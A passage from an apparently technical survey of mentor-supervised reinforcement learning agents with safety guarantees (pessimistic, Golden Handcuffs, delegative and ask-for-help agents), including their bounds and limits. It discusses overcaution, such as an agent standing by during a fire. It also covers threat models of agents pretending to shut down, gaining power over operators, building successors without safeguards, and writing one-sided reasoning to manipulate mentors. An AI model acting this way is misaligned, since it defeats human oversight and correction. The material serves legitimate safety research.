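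"Never" is literal here, so an action that the mentor would take once in a trillion times is not in E. If a tired human mentor has some tiny chance of pressing each key on the console, the corollary doesn't rule out pressing any of them.

The other corollary concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it get something else. These goals are a common worry about advanced agents. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future situation, a plan causes the event and still has a value above 0. They show that, with the same probability as in the theorem, no unprecedented event covered by the theorem is useful to the agent in this sense. This is because the agent values plans by the worst case, and μ_E predicts no further reward once E happens. For example, an agent that has never seized control of its operators' keyboard would see nothing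 to gain from doing so, however far ahead it plans.

### The mentor's share of the responsibility

Neither corollary guarantees that the mentor is harmless. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen described his result as an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if a parameter is high enough. Rubi J. Hudson objected to this summary, arguing that the trained system is only as safe as its mentor, so the mentor has to know what is safe (the forum collects the exchange under *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*).

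Cohen replied that no theorem requires the mentor to know what is safe. The mentor only has to act safely, which is a much easier requirement to meet because safety is so hard to put into words. He added that the corollary about motive holds whatever the mentor does, so the agent will not aim to kill everyone even if its mentor would.

Cohen is right about the difference between knowing and acting. His second answer is sound for an event that can only happen once, such as everybody's death. If an event can happen again, the protection ends once the mentor has caused it. For example, if the mentor opens valve 7 and a positive reward follows, μ_E has assigned probability 0 to what happened, so its weight falls permanently to 0 and the agent may then open the valve itself.

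Some protection remains because more specific events are still unprecedented, such as "somebody opens valve 7 for the second time" or, if the mentor opened it during a shutdown, "somebody opens valve 7 while the plant is running". Each has its own false model that still fits the evidence. But each takes a few more bits to describe, so an agent with a fixed β will respect only some of these finer distinctions.

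A mentor who acts safely when alone may also fail to do so after the agent has acted. Cohen and Hutter's example of the mentor who flips a fair coin shows how. An observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one with a very slight bias towards heads, and E is the event that the observer ever becomes 99 per cent certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the probability of E would be at most 1 in 99. The pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter show that E then happens with probability 1, whatever β is.

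This example is consistent with their own theorem. If β is high enough, the agent very probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor makes it instead, on a step when the agent has asked for help. By then the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer so close to certainty that one more honest flip is enough. A suspicious observer harms nobody, but the same process could push the reading on a pressure gauge past a safe limit. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise this problem for their own agent, and say that researchers must study whether mentors can be relied on never to cause a bad event when they act in a situation shaped by others' past actions.

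### Disasters that arrive later

The theorem is about the action that completes E, and by then it may be too late to do anything else. Suppose one plan earns 0.9 per step but leads to an explosion, E, after 1,000 steps, and another earns 0.85 per step forever. Suppose also that μ_E is the worst model in the top set for the explosive plan. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 1,000 steps ahead hardly count, so the explosive plan is still worth 0.89996 in μ_E, and the agent chooses it.

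The agent reconsiders its plan at every step. Ten steps before the explosion, the plan has a value of only 0.086, and the agent will switch to the safe plan if it still can. If its earlier work has made the explosion unavoidable, every action now causes E and every plan has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then calls the mentor, and the plant explodes whatever the mentor does. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the mentor chose the last action.

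The corollary about motive implies that the agent has no use for the explosion, but the agent could still accept it as a side effect.

Cohen's post replies that "the agent takes an action that eventually causes E, with probability at least p" is itself an event, which happens when the agent takes that action. If the model class covers this event, the theorem applies to it directly. He adds that it may not be in the same complexity class as E. Recognising an explosion may only require checking the latest readings, but recognising an action that will probably lead to one requires forecasting, and the number of possible futures doubles with every yes-or-no observation. The designers would need a larger model class and, if the event's description is also longer, a higher β. For slow disasters, this event matters more than E, so it seems fair to judge the guarantee by the model class and β needed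 to cover it.

### Novelty that would be welcome

An unprecedented event need not be bad. It could be the first cure for a disease, or the first year the plant runs without an accident. For each of these improvements, there is a model in which it ends all reward, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will account for that model when choosing its actions.

Merely reaching a certain timestep can be an unprecedented event. Let E be the event that the agent reaches step 1,000,000, which has a short description. Every action at that step causes E. If μ_E is in the top set, all plans have a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent asks its mentor what to do. The next reward refutes μ_E and the agent carries on. This does no harm, but it shows that the agent's caution has little to do with danger.

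The same caution could be harmful in an emergency. Suppose a fire breaks out and nobody has ever used the fire hose. Using it has a value of 0 in one of the agent's top models, while standing by has a pessimistic value of 0.1, so the agent stands by. It might still get help, because it also asks when the mentor seems likely to do much better. If the models it samples predict that the mentor would use the hose and achieve a value of 0.6, the difference is 0.5, and with noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 the agent asks with probability 0.25. The probability that it asks at least once within ten steps is then about 94 per cent. That may be good enough if a step is a second and the mentor is in the room. If the mentor doesn't know what to do either, the agent will not try anything bold on its own.

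### Safe enough to be useless

If β is high enough for safety, the agent may always defer, as Cohen's own doubts about the agent's usefulness suggest. This is Rohin Shah's main concern in a comment on Cohen's post, though he likes the basic idea. He thinks people underrate the point that, in some sense, avoiding an existential catastrophe only requires AI systems not to do crazy, high-impact things in new situations. The usual approach is to add a separate detector for unfamiliar situations, but the pessimistic agent uses its own beliefs to decide when to defer.

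Shah also uses an example from Inverse Reward Design to explain why uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough. In this earlier method, an agent treats the reward function its designers wrote only as evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot trained without lava comes across a lava tile. The method makes the robot uncertain about the lava's reward, but the average over its guesses is still 0, the same as for harmless ground, so a robot that maximises the average might walk across. To stay off the lava, its planning has to avoid risk, as the pessimistic agent's does.

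He doubts pessimism and impact measures because both are meant to rule out catastrophes without any information about what people value. An impact measure penalises large changes, and pessimism in effect penalises new ones, so an agent of either kind will block many changes that people would want.

Cohen's later essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests ways to make pessimism less restrictive. One is to use more training data, so that plausible models have to fit the evidence that certain courses of action have turned out fine. Another is to make the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions. For example, an agent trained on examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is currently lying, while staying neutral about unrelated questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

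Selective pessimism would probably require a much lower degree of pessimism. If the training data contain many punished lies, a model in which lying is always punished explains those data, whereas μ_E takes more bits to describe than the true environment and explains the data no better. But the designers have to choose what the agent is pessimistic about. An agent that is pessimistic only about lying doesn't protect against dangers the designers didn't think of, and that protection was the attraction of the theorem.

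On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen acknowledged that his agent assumes realizability, is intractable and might need an extremely long training period. He called these problems of computer science rather than philosophy. This is plausible for the running time, but less so for the size of c_E, because faster computers don't shorten the description of a catastrophe. A different programming language could shorten it, but its designer would have to know which catastrophes should have short descriptions.

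Cohen's last defence in *Safety cases for Pessimism* is that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true as long as nobody changes the agent. But its operators will want some work out of it, and they can turn β down and may not notice when they have gone too far. If the truth has a weight of 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing about even a ten-bit event once β falls below about 0.9995.

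## Making the agent fear a loss larger than any it has seen

Designers can also make an agent cautious without changing how it plans, by making it believe it could lose a great deal. The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen maximises its expected reward, as AIXI does. The true environment always gives it a reward between 0 and 1, but its world-models may predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent therefore always considers a negative reward possible, though it never receives one.

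Suppose the agent's familiar work pays 0.9 per step, and a new scheme will pay either 1 forever or −L forever. If the agent gives the loss a probability p, the scheme is worth

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1).

With L = 1,000, this is less than 0.9 once p exceeds 0.1/1,001, or about 1 in 10,000. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would accept the scheme at any p below 1 in 10.

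The name comes from the employee who is paid too well to risk leaving, but the size of the agent's usual reward matters less than the name suggests. An agent whose familiar work earns a reward of only 0.1 still refuses the scheme once p exceeds about 1 in 1,100. Designers could get the same effect by keeping the imagined rewards between 0 and 1 and compressing the true ones into roughly the top thousandth of that range.

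### When a mentor takes over

Sometimes every option looks dangerous, so the agent also has one or more mentors. At each step it calculates V\*(ξ, h), the highest value any policy has under its mixture of world-models. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for that step. True rewards are never negative, so the value can fall that low only if the agent fears a loss.

With L = 1,000, this override triggers only if the agent's best plan carries at least about a 1 in 500 chance of permanent ruin. The agent turns down an optional risk of 1 in 10,000, but it follows its best plan without help if that plan carries a risk of 1 in 1,000.

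Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a random mentor and follows it for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the chance of a mentor taking over at step one million is 1 in 100, and it then acts for 230 steps, so mentors are acting about 70 per cent of the time. This falls to about 26 per cent at a billion steps and 4 per cent at a trillion.

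The rollouts are this long because a mentor's strategy may yield reward only at the end. The 2020 worst-case agent decides at every step whether to ask the mentor, so it may rarely follow such a strategy to the end. The Golden Handcuffs agent completes every rollout it starts, which helps Ebtekar and Cohen prove finite bounds.

### How often the override can happen

Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps on which V\*(ξ, h) is −1 or lower is at most

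L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a true environment with prior weight 0.5, that is about 69,000 steps. The random rollouts never stop altogether, but their share of the agent's time tends to 0.

The proof limits how long the agent can keep expecting losses that never come. Let α be the probability that the mixture gives to a negative reward at the next step. A second forecaster makes the same predictions as the mixture, except that it rules out this negative reward. When the reward is not negative, the second forecaster's probability for what happened exceeds the mixture's by a factor that averages at least 1/(1 − α) on a logarithmic scale. On average, the second forecaster cannot predict better than the true environment μ. The true environment's probability for what happens is at most 1/w(μ) times the mixture's, because the mixture includes μ with weight w(μ). The expected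 sum of α over all steps is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)).

The limit is s times as large for rewards s steps ahead, and averaging it over the discount weights gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor L appears because a value of −1 requires a discounted probability of loss of at least 1/L.

Discounting is essential here because, under a universal prior, an agent's confidence that it will never receive a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. It usually becomes confident about the near future much sooner.

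### Regret against the best mentor

At every step, the capability theorem compares the best mentor's value, V(τ, μ, h), with the agent's, V(π, μ, h). The difference is squared if the mentor's value is higher and counts as 0 otherwise. The expected sum of these squares over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · ln T, so the share of steps on which the agent is worse than the best mentor by any fixed margin tends to 0. The best mentor can differ from step to step, but mentors the agent hardly ever picks do not count.

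Both values start from the agent's current history h, so this kind of regret doesn't count irreversible errors the agent has already made. Plaut and colleagues' objection to the 2020 performance theorem applies equally to this one.

The full bound also has large constants. Several of its terms grow with L², and one grows with L³. With a single mentor, L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, the bound is uninformative until about 7 × 10²⁰ steps, because before then it is larger than T, which the sum of squares can never exceed. The agent may learn far faster than the bound guarantees, and the 2020 theorem gave no rate.

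### Novelty as a short stopping rule

The safety theorem has to provide the protection against irreversible errors, and it needs a measure of how novel a moment is. This measure is the moment's stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly the present moment. Ebtekar and Cohen take the concept from Vovk and Pavlovic's *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016) and Andreev, Posobin and Shen's *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017).

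"Halt the first time valve 7 opens" is a short program, so that moment is novel. An uneventful moment may have no shorter description than its step number, and a number like 48,213,907 takes about 26 bits to write down.

The stopping probability M(h) is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at h. These chances add up to less than 1 over all the moments in one history. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more, however long the agent lives.

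The safety theorem states that, for some constant C, a mentor acts whenever M(h) is at least C/(L + 1). When the agent acts for itself, it never takes an action that would raise M(h) to that threshold or above.

To prove this, take any world-model and any stopping program. A slightly longer program can run both, reporting what the world-model predicts until the stopping program halts, and a reward of −L forever after that. Let k be the number of extra bits this takes. Together, all such programs give a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ · M(h) to ruin starting now. The best value the agent can expect is then at most

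1 − (L + 1) · 2⁻ᵏ · M(h),

which is −1 or lower once M(h) reaches 2ᵏ⁺¹/(L + 1).

The 2020 precedent theorem also relies on false models that predict ruin, but the one that matters there is a copy of the true environment, so it loses weight whenever the true environment does. Here every world-model has its own ruinous copies, so whichever models the evidence favours, models with a fixed fraction of the weight still predict ruin at a novel moment. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on w(μ), and it holds on every history instead of with high probability. The true environment doesn't have to be in the class, provided the mixture gives the agent's history some probability.

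A corollary puts this in terms of events. Let E be an event that some program can always decide, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C′),

where C′ is another constant, the agent never causes E by its own choice until a mentor has caused it.

Some protection remains after that. If L is a million times larger than the corollary requires, the agent cannot cause E by its own choice until E has happened more than 6,000 times. The 2020 agent could lose its fear of E after E had happened once. The Golden Handcuffs agent also hands control to a mentor as soon as E first happens, and the mentor can shut it down.

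The agent's first steps are all novel, because their step numbers are short. If we ignore the constants, an agent with L = 10¹² leaves roughly its first billion steps to mentors. Cohen and Hutter only recommended such a mentor-led start, but here it follows from the agent's beliefs.

### Setting L and the threshold

L has to double for every extra bit in the description of E. It must be about 1,000 if K(E) + C′ is 10 bits, about 10¹⁵ if it is 50, and about 10³⁰ if it is 100. Nobody has calculated C′, which has to cover the instructions for making a ruinous copy of a world-model. The value of 1,000 in the opening example therefore gives almost no proven protection. But at L = 2⁵⁰, the capability bound in the earlier example guarantees nothing until about 10⁹³ steps. Under the results proved so far, an L large enough for safety makes the capability bound useless in practice.

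A larger L does help with delayed disasters, such as the explosion 1,000 steps ahead that a worst case of 0 did little to discourage. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1,000, even if the agent is certain to receive −L from that step on, the plan's value drops by only about 0.04. With L at a million, the value drops by about 43.

The threshold has to be below 0. If it were 0, ordinary bad luck could bring the value down to it, and the limit on the number of overrides would no longer hold. Beyond that, its size relative to L matters. Lowering the threshold from −1 to −10 divides the limit on overrides by 10, but by the same proof the agent then needs an L about 5.5 times larger for the same protection.

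### Compared with the worst-case agent

| | Worst-case agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting for caution | β, close to 1 | L, large |
| How it plans | For the worst model in the top set | For the average of all models |
| When a mentor acts | When the mentor seems likely to do much better, or every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 | When the best value is −1 or lower, and in random rollouts |
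| Performance | Matches one mentor in the limit | Matches the best of several, with a bound on regret |
| Safety | Holds with high probability, which depends on w(μ) | Holds on every history if L is large enough |
| Hypotheses about the mentor | Must include the mentor's true policy | None needed |
| True rewards | At least some small positive number | Never negative |

In effect, 1/L replaces 1 − β. Unlike β, L can be set without allowing for w(μ) or a tolerated chance of failure. But the penalty for a long description remains, which was already the more serious problem.

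The new agent is also simpler, but it explores less selectively, because its random rollouts happen whether or not there is anything to learn from them. The new safety proof uses a universal prior, which no computer can calculate. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the 2020 method of limiting the models' running time could be adapted, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow.

### What the designers concede

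Like the 2020 agent, this one doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If E is an achievement beyond all the mentors, an L large enough to cover E also prevents the agent from achieving it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. They also want experiments to test whether any setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

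The agent plans as if no mentor will ever override it. This resembles an older proposal for shutdown buttons, in which the agent acts as if no one will ever press the button and so has no reason to guard it. But if that agent learns that its operators will scrap it when the button seems broken, it might pretend to shut down when they press it, and look for ways to gain power over them so that it never has to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their override to be more robust because the agent's own estimate triggers it, and a mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down. They concede that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor in control of the original may be powerless to stop.

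### What happens when the predictions are only approximate

Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could be used in place of the universal prior. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examined how this would affect the override in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. Let b be the largest error in the probability that the approximate model gives to any set of futures, under any policy the agent considers. The calculated value can then be wrong by as much as (L + 1) · b, so the override is reliable only when the ideal value is further than that from the threshold.

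With L = 1,000, an error of just 0.001 can move the value from 0 to the threshold of −1. Suwandi shows that designers can avoid missing any override by raising the threshold by (L + 1) · b. But for an error of 0.002, this would raise the threshold above 1, the highest possible value, so the agent would always defer.

The errors are also likely to be largest where the override matters most. Training keeps a model's average error (measured by KL divergence) small, but the error after a history that occurs once in a million training runs can be a million times the average. In one of Suwandi's examples, the model is perfect except after a rare observation, where it gives probability 1/2 to something that is certain. As the observation becomes rarer, the average error shrinks towards 0, but the value calculated after the observation stays wrong by 1/2.

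An approximate agent can call its mentor at the right times and still act differently from the ideal agent in between. Suwandi imagines two equally likely worlds, where one action succeeds only in the first world and another only in the second. The ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing the first action, while the approximate agent slightly overrates the second and chooses that. Neither asks for help, so in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails, and in the second world the results are reversed. The approximation therefore does no harm on average, and Suwandi says that the example doesn't contradict the original theorem. But a safety proof for an approximate agent would have to cover the actions it takes between calls to its mentor, as well as the timing of those calls.

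## Asking for help with a bound on total loss

The performance theorems for the 2020 worst-case agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent compare the agent with its mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so they can hold even for an agent stuck in a trap. Stronger assumptions about the world and the mentor make it possible to bound the agent's total loss from its first step, including losses from entering traps.

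### A mentor who is safe but not always right

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for worlds with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward of each state and has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies what every action does in every state and how likely the mentor is to take that action there. The bound measures the agent's loss against following the best possible policy from the start, which is a more demanding benchmark than the mentor's policy.

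Kosoy requires the mentor to be "ε-sane", which means meeting two conditions in every state. First, the mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, which rules out traps but allows temporary losses. Second, the mentor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

A sane mentor can still perform badly. If an agent faces a row of slot machines, none of them dangerous, a mentor who picks at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always asked this mentor would stay safe, but it would never do better than chance. To come close to the best policy, the agent has to learn to outperform its mentor.

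### Deciding when to ask

The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling and draws a new hypothesis from its posterior after a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis still on its list. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action here, the agent asks the mentor to act instead. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes this check is one the real mentor might take, so it doesn't lead into a trap.

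For example, an agent that runs a pump might have two equally likely hypotheses. In one, high speed is the best setting and the mentor uses it 5 per cent of the time. In the other, high speed bursts the pipe and the mentor never uses it. When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it wants to use high speed, but it asks the mentor because of the second. If the mentor chooses high speed, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can then use high speed every time, while the mentor still uses it only 5 per cent of the time.

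If the mentor chooses low speed, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis fall to 0.95 times their previous value. After about 90 such answers, its weight drops below 0.01. A smaller ε would make each answer less informative, so the agent would have to ask more often.

The agent also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, because a very improbable hypothesis could otherwise keep it asking for help for a very long time. It may discard the true hypothesis this way, but that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/N, so the chance of this is at most ηN by the martingale argument described earlier. ηN is one of the terms in Kosoy's regret bound.

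With suitable settings, regret (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of queries grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent look 10,000 times further ahead. The bound on regret falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the agent makes about ten times as many queries over its life. The designers have to choose γ first and then set the algorithm's parameters to match.

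The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, roughly as N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, it guarantees nothing until 1 − γ is below 10⁻¹⁸. Averaged over the hypotheses, the bound is 1,000 times smaller and becomes informative when 1 − γ is around 10⁻⁶. Either way, the guarantee is useful only for short lists of hypotheses and is far from covering the class of all computable environments.

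### What the mentor has to understand

To avoid every trap in every state, the mentor may need deep judgment, including an understanding of what the agent has been doing. Suppose the agent asks for help halfway through building a nuclear reactor, and the mentor doesn't know how reactors work. A mentor who acts sensibly when left alone might now do something disastrous. This could happen even if the mentor might have chosen each of the agent's actions, because the mentor would take over without knowing the reasoning behind them.

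Kosoy agrees that this is a real problem, and suggests that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning, which counts as part of the world the agent acts in. A sensible mentor would write down an explanation of how a reactor works before building it. The agent is only allowed to do what the mentor might do, so it would have to write one too, and the mentor could read it before taking over. Kosoy concedes that this isn't a complete defence against manipulation. The agent could write down every argument the mentor might think of for a plan, and leave out all the arguments against it.

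The diary makes the assumption easier to believe, but the 2019 theorem doesn't model the diary. The theorem assumes that the mentor is sane in every state, including states that only the agent would have brought about. Ebtekar and Cohen left the same question open for their agent.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the general method as solving the problem for humans with convenient properties and then removing those properties. A related scheme, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, requires the mentor's most likely action to be the best one. The 2019 scheme only requires the mentor to take the best action sometimes and to avoid traps. A third scheme, HTDL, requires weaker assumptions than either.

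### Multiplying the chances of survival

A finite list of states is a serious restriction, since a general agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removed this restriction by first setting reward aside and requiring only that the agent avoid catastrophe. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for its whole life.

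Small risks add up in such a product. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Most learning theory only asks that the average loss per step tend to 0, which allows the total to grow without limit. Plaut and colleagues ask for the total to tend to 0. They define multiplicative regret as

log(the mentor's chance of survival) − log(the agent's chance of survival).

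If the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.90, the multiplicative regret is about 0.095. The logarithm matters when the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor survives with probability 0.01 and the agent with probability 0.0001, the difference between the two probabilities is less than 0.01, but the multiplicative regret is about 4.6.

The total loss tends to 0 as the planned lifetime T grows. Designers who plan for a billion steps make the agent more careful from the start than designers who plan for a million, so the result doesn't mean that a given agent's losses shrink as it ages.

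The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the true risks, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every pattern of risks that satisfies the assumptions.

### Similar situations, similar risks

To learn from a finite number of answers, the agent needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe as the right action for a similar input. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of surviving action a on input x, let πᵐ be the mentor's policy, and let x′ be another input. The assumption is that for some constant L,

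| μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Their example is a doctor reading X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same location and density. With L = 0.05 per millimetre, treating the larger spot like the smaller one lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.005.

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization is not enough by itself. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that queries the mentor on a share of time steps tending to 0 is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

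The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent with the other sections. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and slightly dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as L permits. Suppose L = 1 and there are 100,000 sections, a million steps and 10,000 queries. The agent never makes a query in at least 90 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 45 per cent of all steps. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but 450,000 of them reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 32 per cent.

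The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than c" has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c gives "operate" for a smaller spot and "don't operate" for a larger one.

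But an opponent who picks the inputs can still force a learner to make endless mistakes about c, by always choosing a point in the middle of the range where c might lie. The Littlestone dimension counts the mistakes that such an opponent can force, and for these rules it is infinite. The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and inputs that no opponent can choose so precisely. Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions when no mistake is fatal. An agent that can learn a class of policies in that setting can therefore also learn it when some mistakes are fatal, provided it has a mentor and local generalization holds.

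### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not accomplish much. In the paper with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward, in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They believe it is the first of its kind. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and act separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly T.

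The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe and effective agent through three reductions, each using a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. The numerical example used here has a million steps, states on a line of length 1, two actions and L = 1, and it ignores constants and logarithms.

The method starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action at each step and is then shown the correct one. If the mentor's policy is in a class with Littlestone dimension d, some algorithm makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs. Because the agent should not ask for help at every step, it asks at random on about k of the T steps, and the algorithm learns only from those. This increases the number of mistakes by a factor of at most T/k. With d = 1 and k = 32,000, the algorithm makes up to about 32 mistakes in a million steps.

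Any of these 32 mistakes could be fatal in a dangerous world, so the next reduction limits the loss from each one. The agent works out which action the algorithm would take by default. It then looks for an earlier state, within a distance ε of the present one, in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the default action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. A state can therefore be close to many earlier ones and still count as unfamiliar, if the mentor never took the proposed action in any of them.

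Local generalization implies that a wrong action that passes this test lowers the chance of survival by at most Lε. With ε = 0.001, the 32 mistakes together lower it by at most 0.032. The test adds only a few thousand queries, because about 1,000 well-spaced states are enough to cover the line for each action.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts:

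- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's actions earn there.

Suppose the mentor earns 0.9 per step. In the states the agent visits, the mentor's actions would earn 0.7 per step, and the agent's own actions earn 0.65. The agent's loss is then 0.25 per step, of which 0.2 is state-based and 0.05 is action-based. In Hell, no action earns anything, so the agent has no action-based regret and all its loss is state-based.

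To bound the state-based part, the proof relies on the survival guarantee holding for every pattern of risks at once. It can therefore treat ending up in any chosen set of states, such as those in which a robot lies at the bottom of the harbour, as the catastrophe. This requires local generalization to hold for the effects of actions too. In the running example, the agent's probability of being in the chosen set at any step is at most about 0.03 higher than the mentor's. Since this is true of every set, the agent's states are distributed much like the mentor's, and the agent loses at most about 32,000 units of reward over a million steps.

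This guarantee allows for an agent that does no better than its mentor. It doesn't use the rewards it receives, so it has no evidence that another action would be better than the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy because it knows the rewards and has a short list of hypotheses about what actions do.

### The price of many dimensions

If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bounds on regret and on queries both grow with T as

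T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This is always slower than T itself, so the share of steps on which the agent asks tends to 0. But the exponent is already 3/4 for n = 1, and it approaches 1 as n grows. For T = 1,000,000, again ignoring constants, the theorem gives the following:

| Dimension n | Queries | Share of all steps | Distance ε that counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
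| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | 0.87 |

The bound on regret is just as large, so with ten dimensions the agent may ask for help on half of its steps and still lose half of the reward. To bring both shares down to 1 per cent, the agent must run for 10⁸ steps if n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ steps if n = 10.

The problem is the number of queries needed to cover the space. Halving ε halves the loss from each mistake, but it multiplies the number of states needed to cover an n-dimensional space by 2ⁿ. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts, so that its queries don't have to cover the whole space. It would also help if the states the agent actually encounters varied in only a few ways, as photographs of one stretch of road do, even though each contains millions of numbers.

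For n = 1, an earlier version of the method in the 2024 paper has a bound on queries that grows as T^(5/6) and a bound on the total loss of survival that falls as T^(−1/3). For a million steps, these bounds are 100,000 queries and a loss of 0.01. The later version's bound on queries is a third as large, but its bound on the loss is about three times as large.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

The agent has to know how far the present state is from the ones it has asked about, measured in a description of states for which local generalization holds, but it doesn't have to know L or the description itself. For example, if the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at exactly 3 mm, the agent's measure of distance has to put spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

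Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that recognises when an input is unlike anything the agent has learned from. They call building one a major open problem. Existing detectors may also measure the wrong kind of distance, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether any standard method uses a distance for which local generalization holds.

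The proof allows the detector very few errors. In the running example, the agent makes up to 32 mistakes, and it survives them because each happens very close to a state where the same action was right. If the detector wrongly passes just three unfamiliar states, and the agent's action in each has an even chance of being fatal, the agent has a one in eight chance of surviving all three. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on the states that matter would therefore give almost no protection.

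Sharp boundaries cause a related problem even if the detector is perfect. A robot two metres from the edge of a quay can safely drive forward, but not once it reaches the edge. If its chance of surviving that action drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.001, then L has to be at least 1,000. The bound on lost survival for a million steps then rises from 0.032 to 32, which is too large to guarantee anything. The agent would need about 10¹⁶ steps to bring the bound down to 0.1.

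The Golden Handcuffs agent may call its mentor merely because it has reached step 1,000,000. An agent that measures novelty by distance avoids this, because it carries on as usual if the state is close to earlier ones. But it can miss a danger that depends on the order of past events, unless the state description records that order.

The method has other practical limits. The agent has to observe the whole state and know which class the mentor's policy comes from. The algorithm also begins by building a list of representative policies, which takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use.

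### Doing nothing when nobody can help

As the number of AI systems grows, there may not be enough people to supervise them all. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can learn if it has no mentor but can always decline to act. For each input, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or commits, which means running a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

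The policy is known to work on one familiar input, and an input's distance from it measures how unfamiliar that input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had committed.

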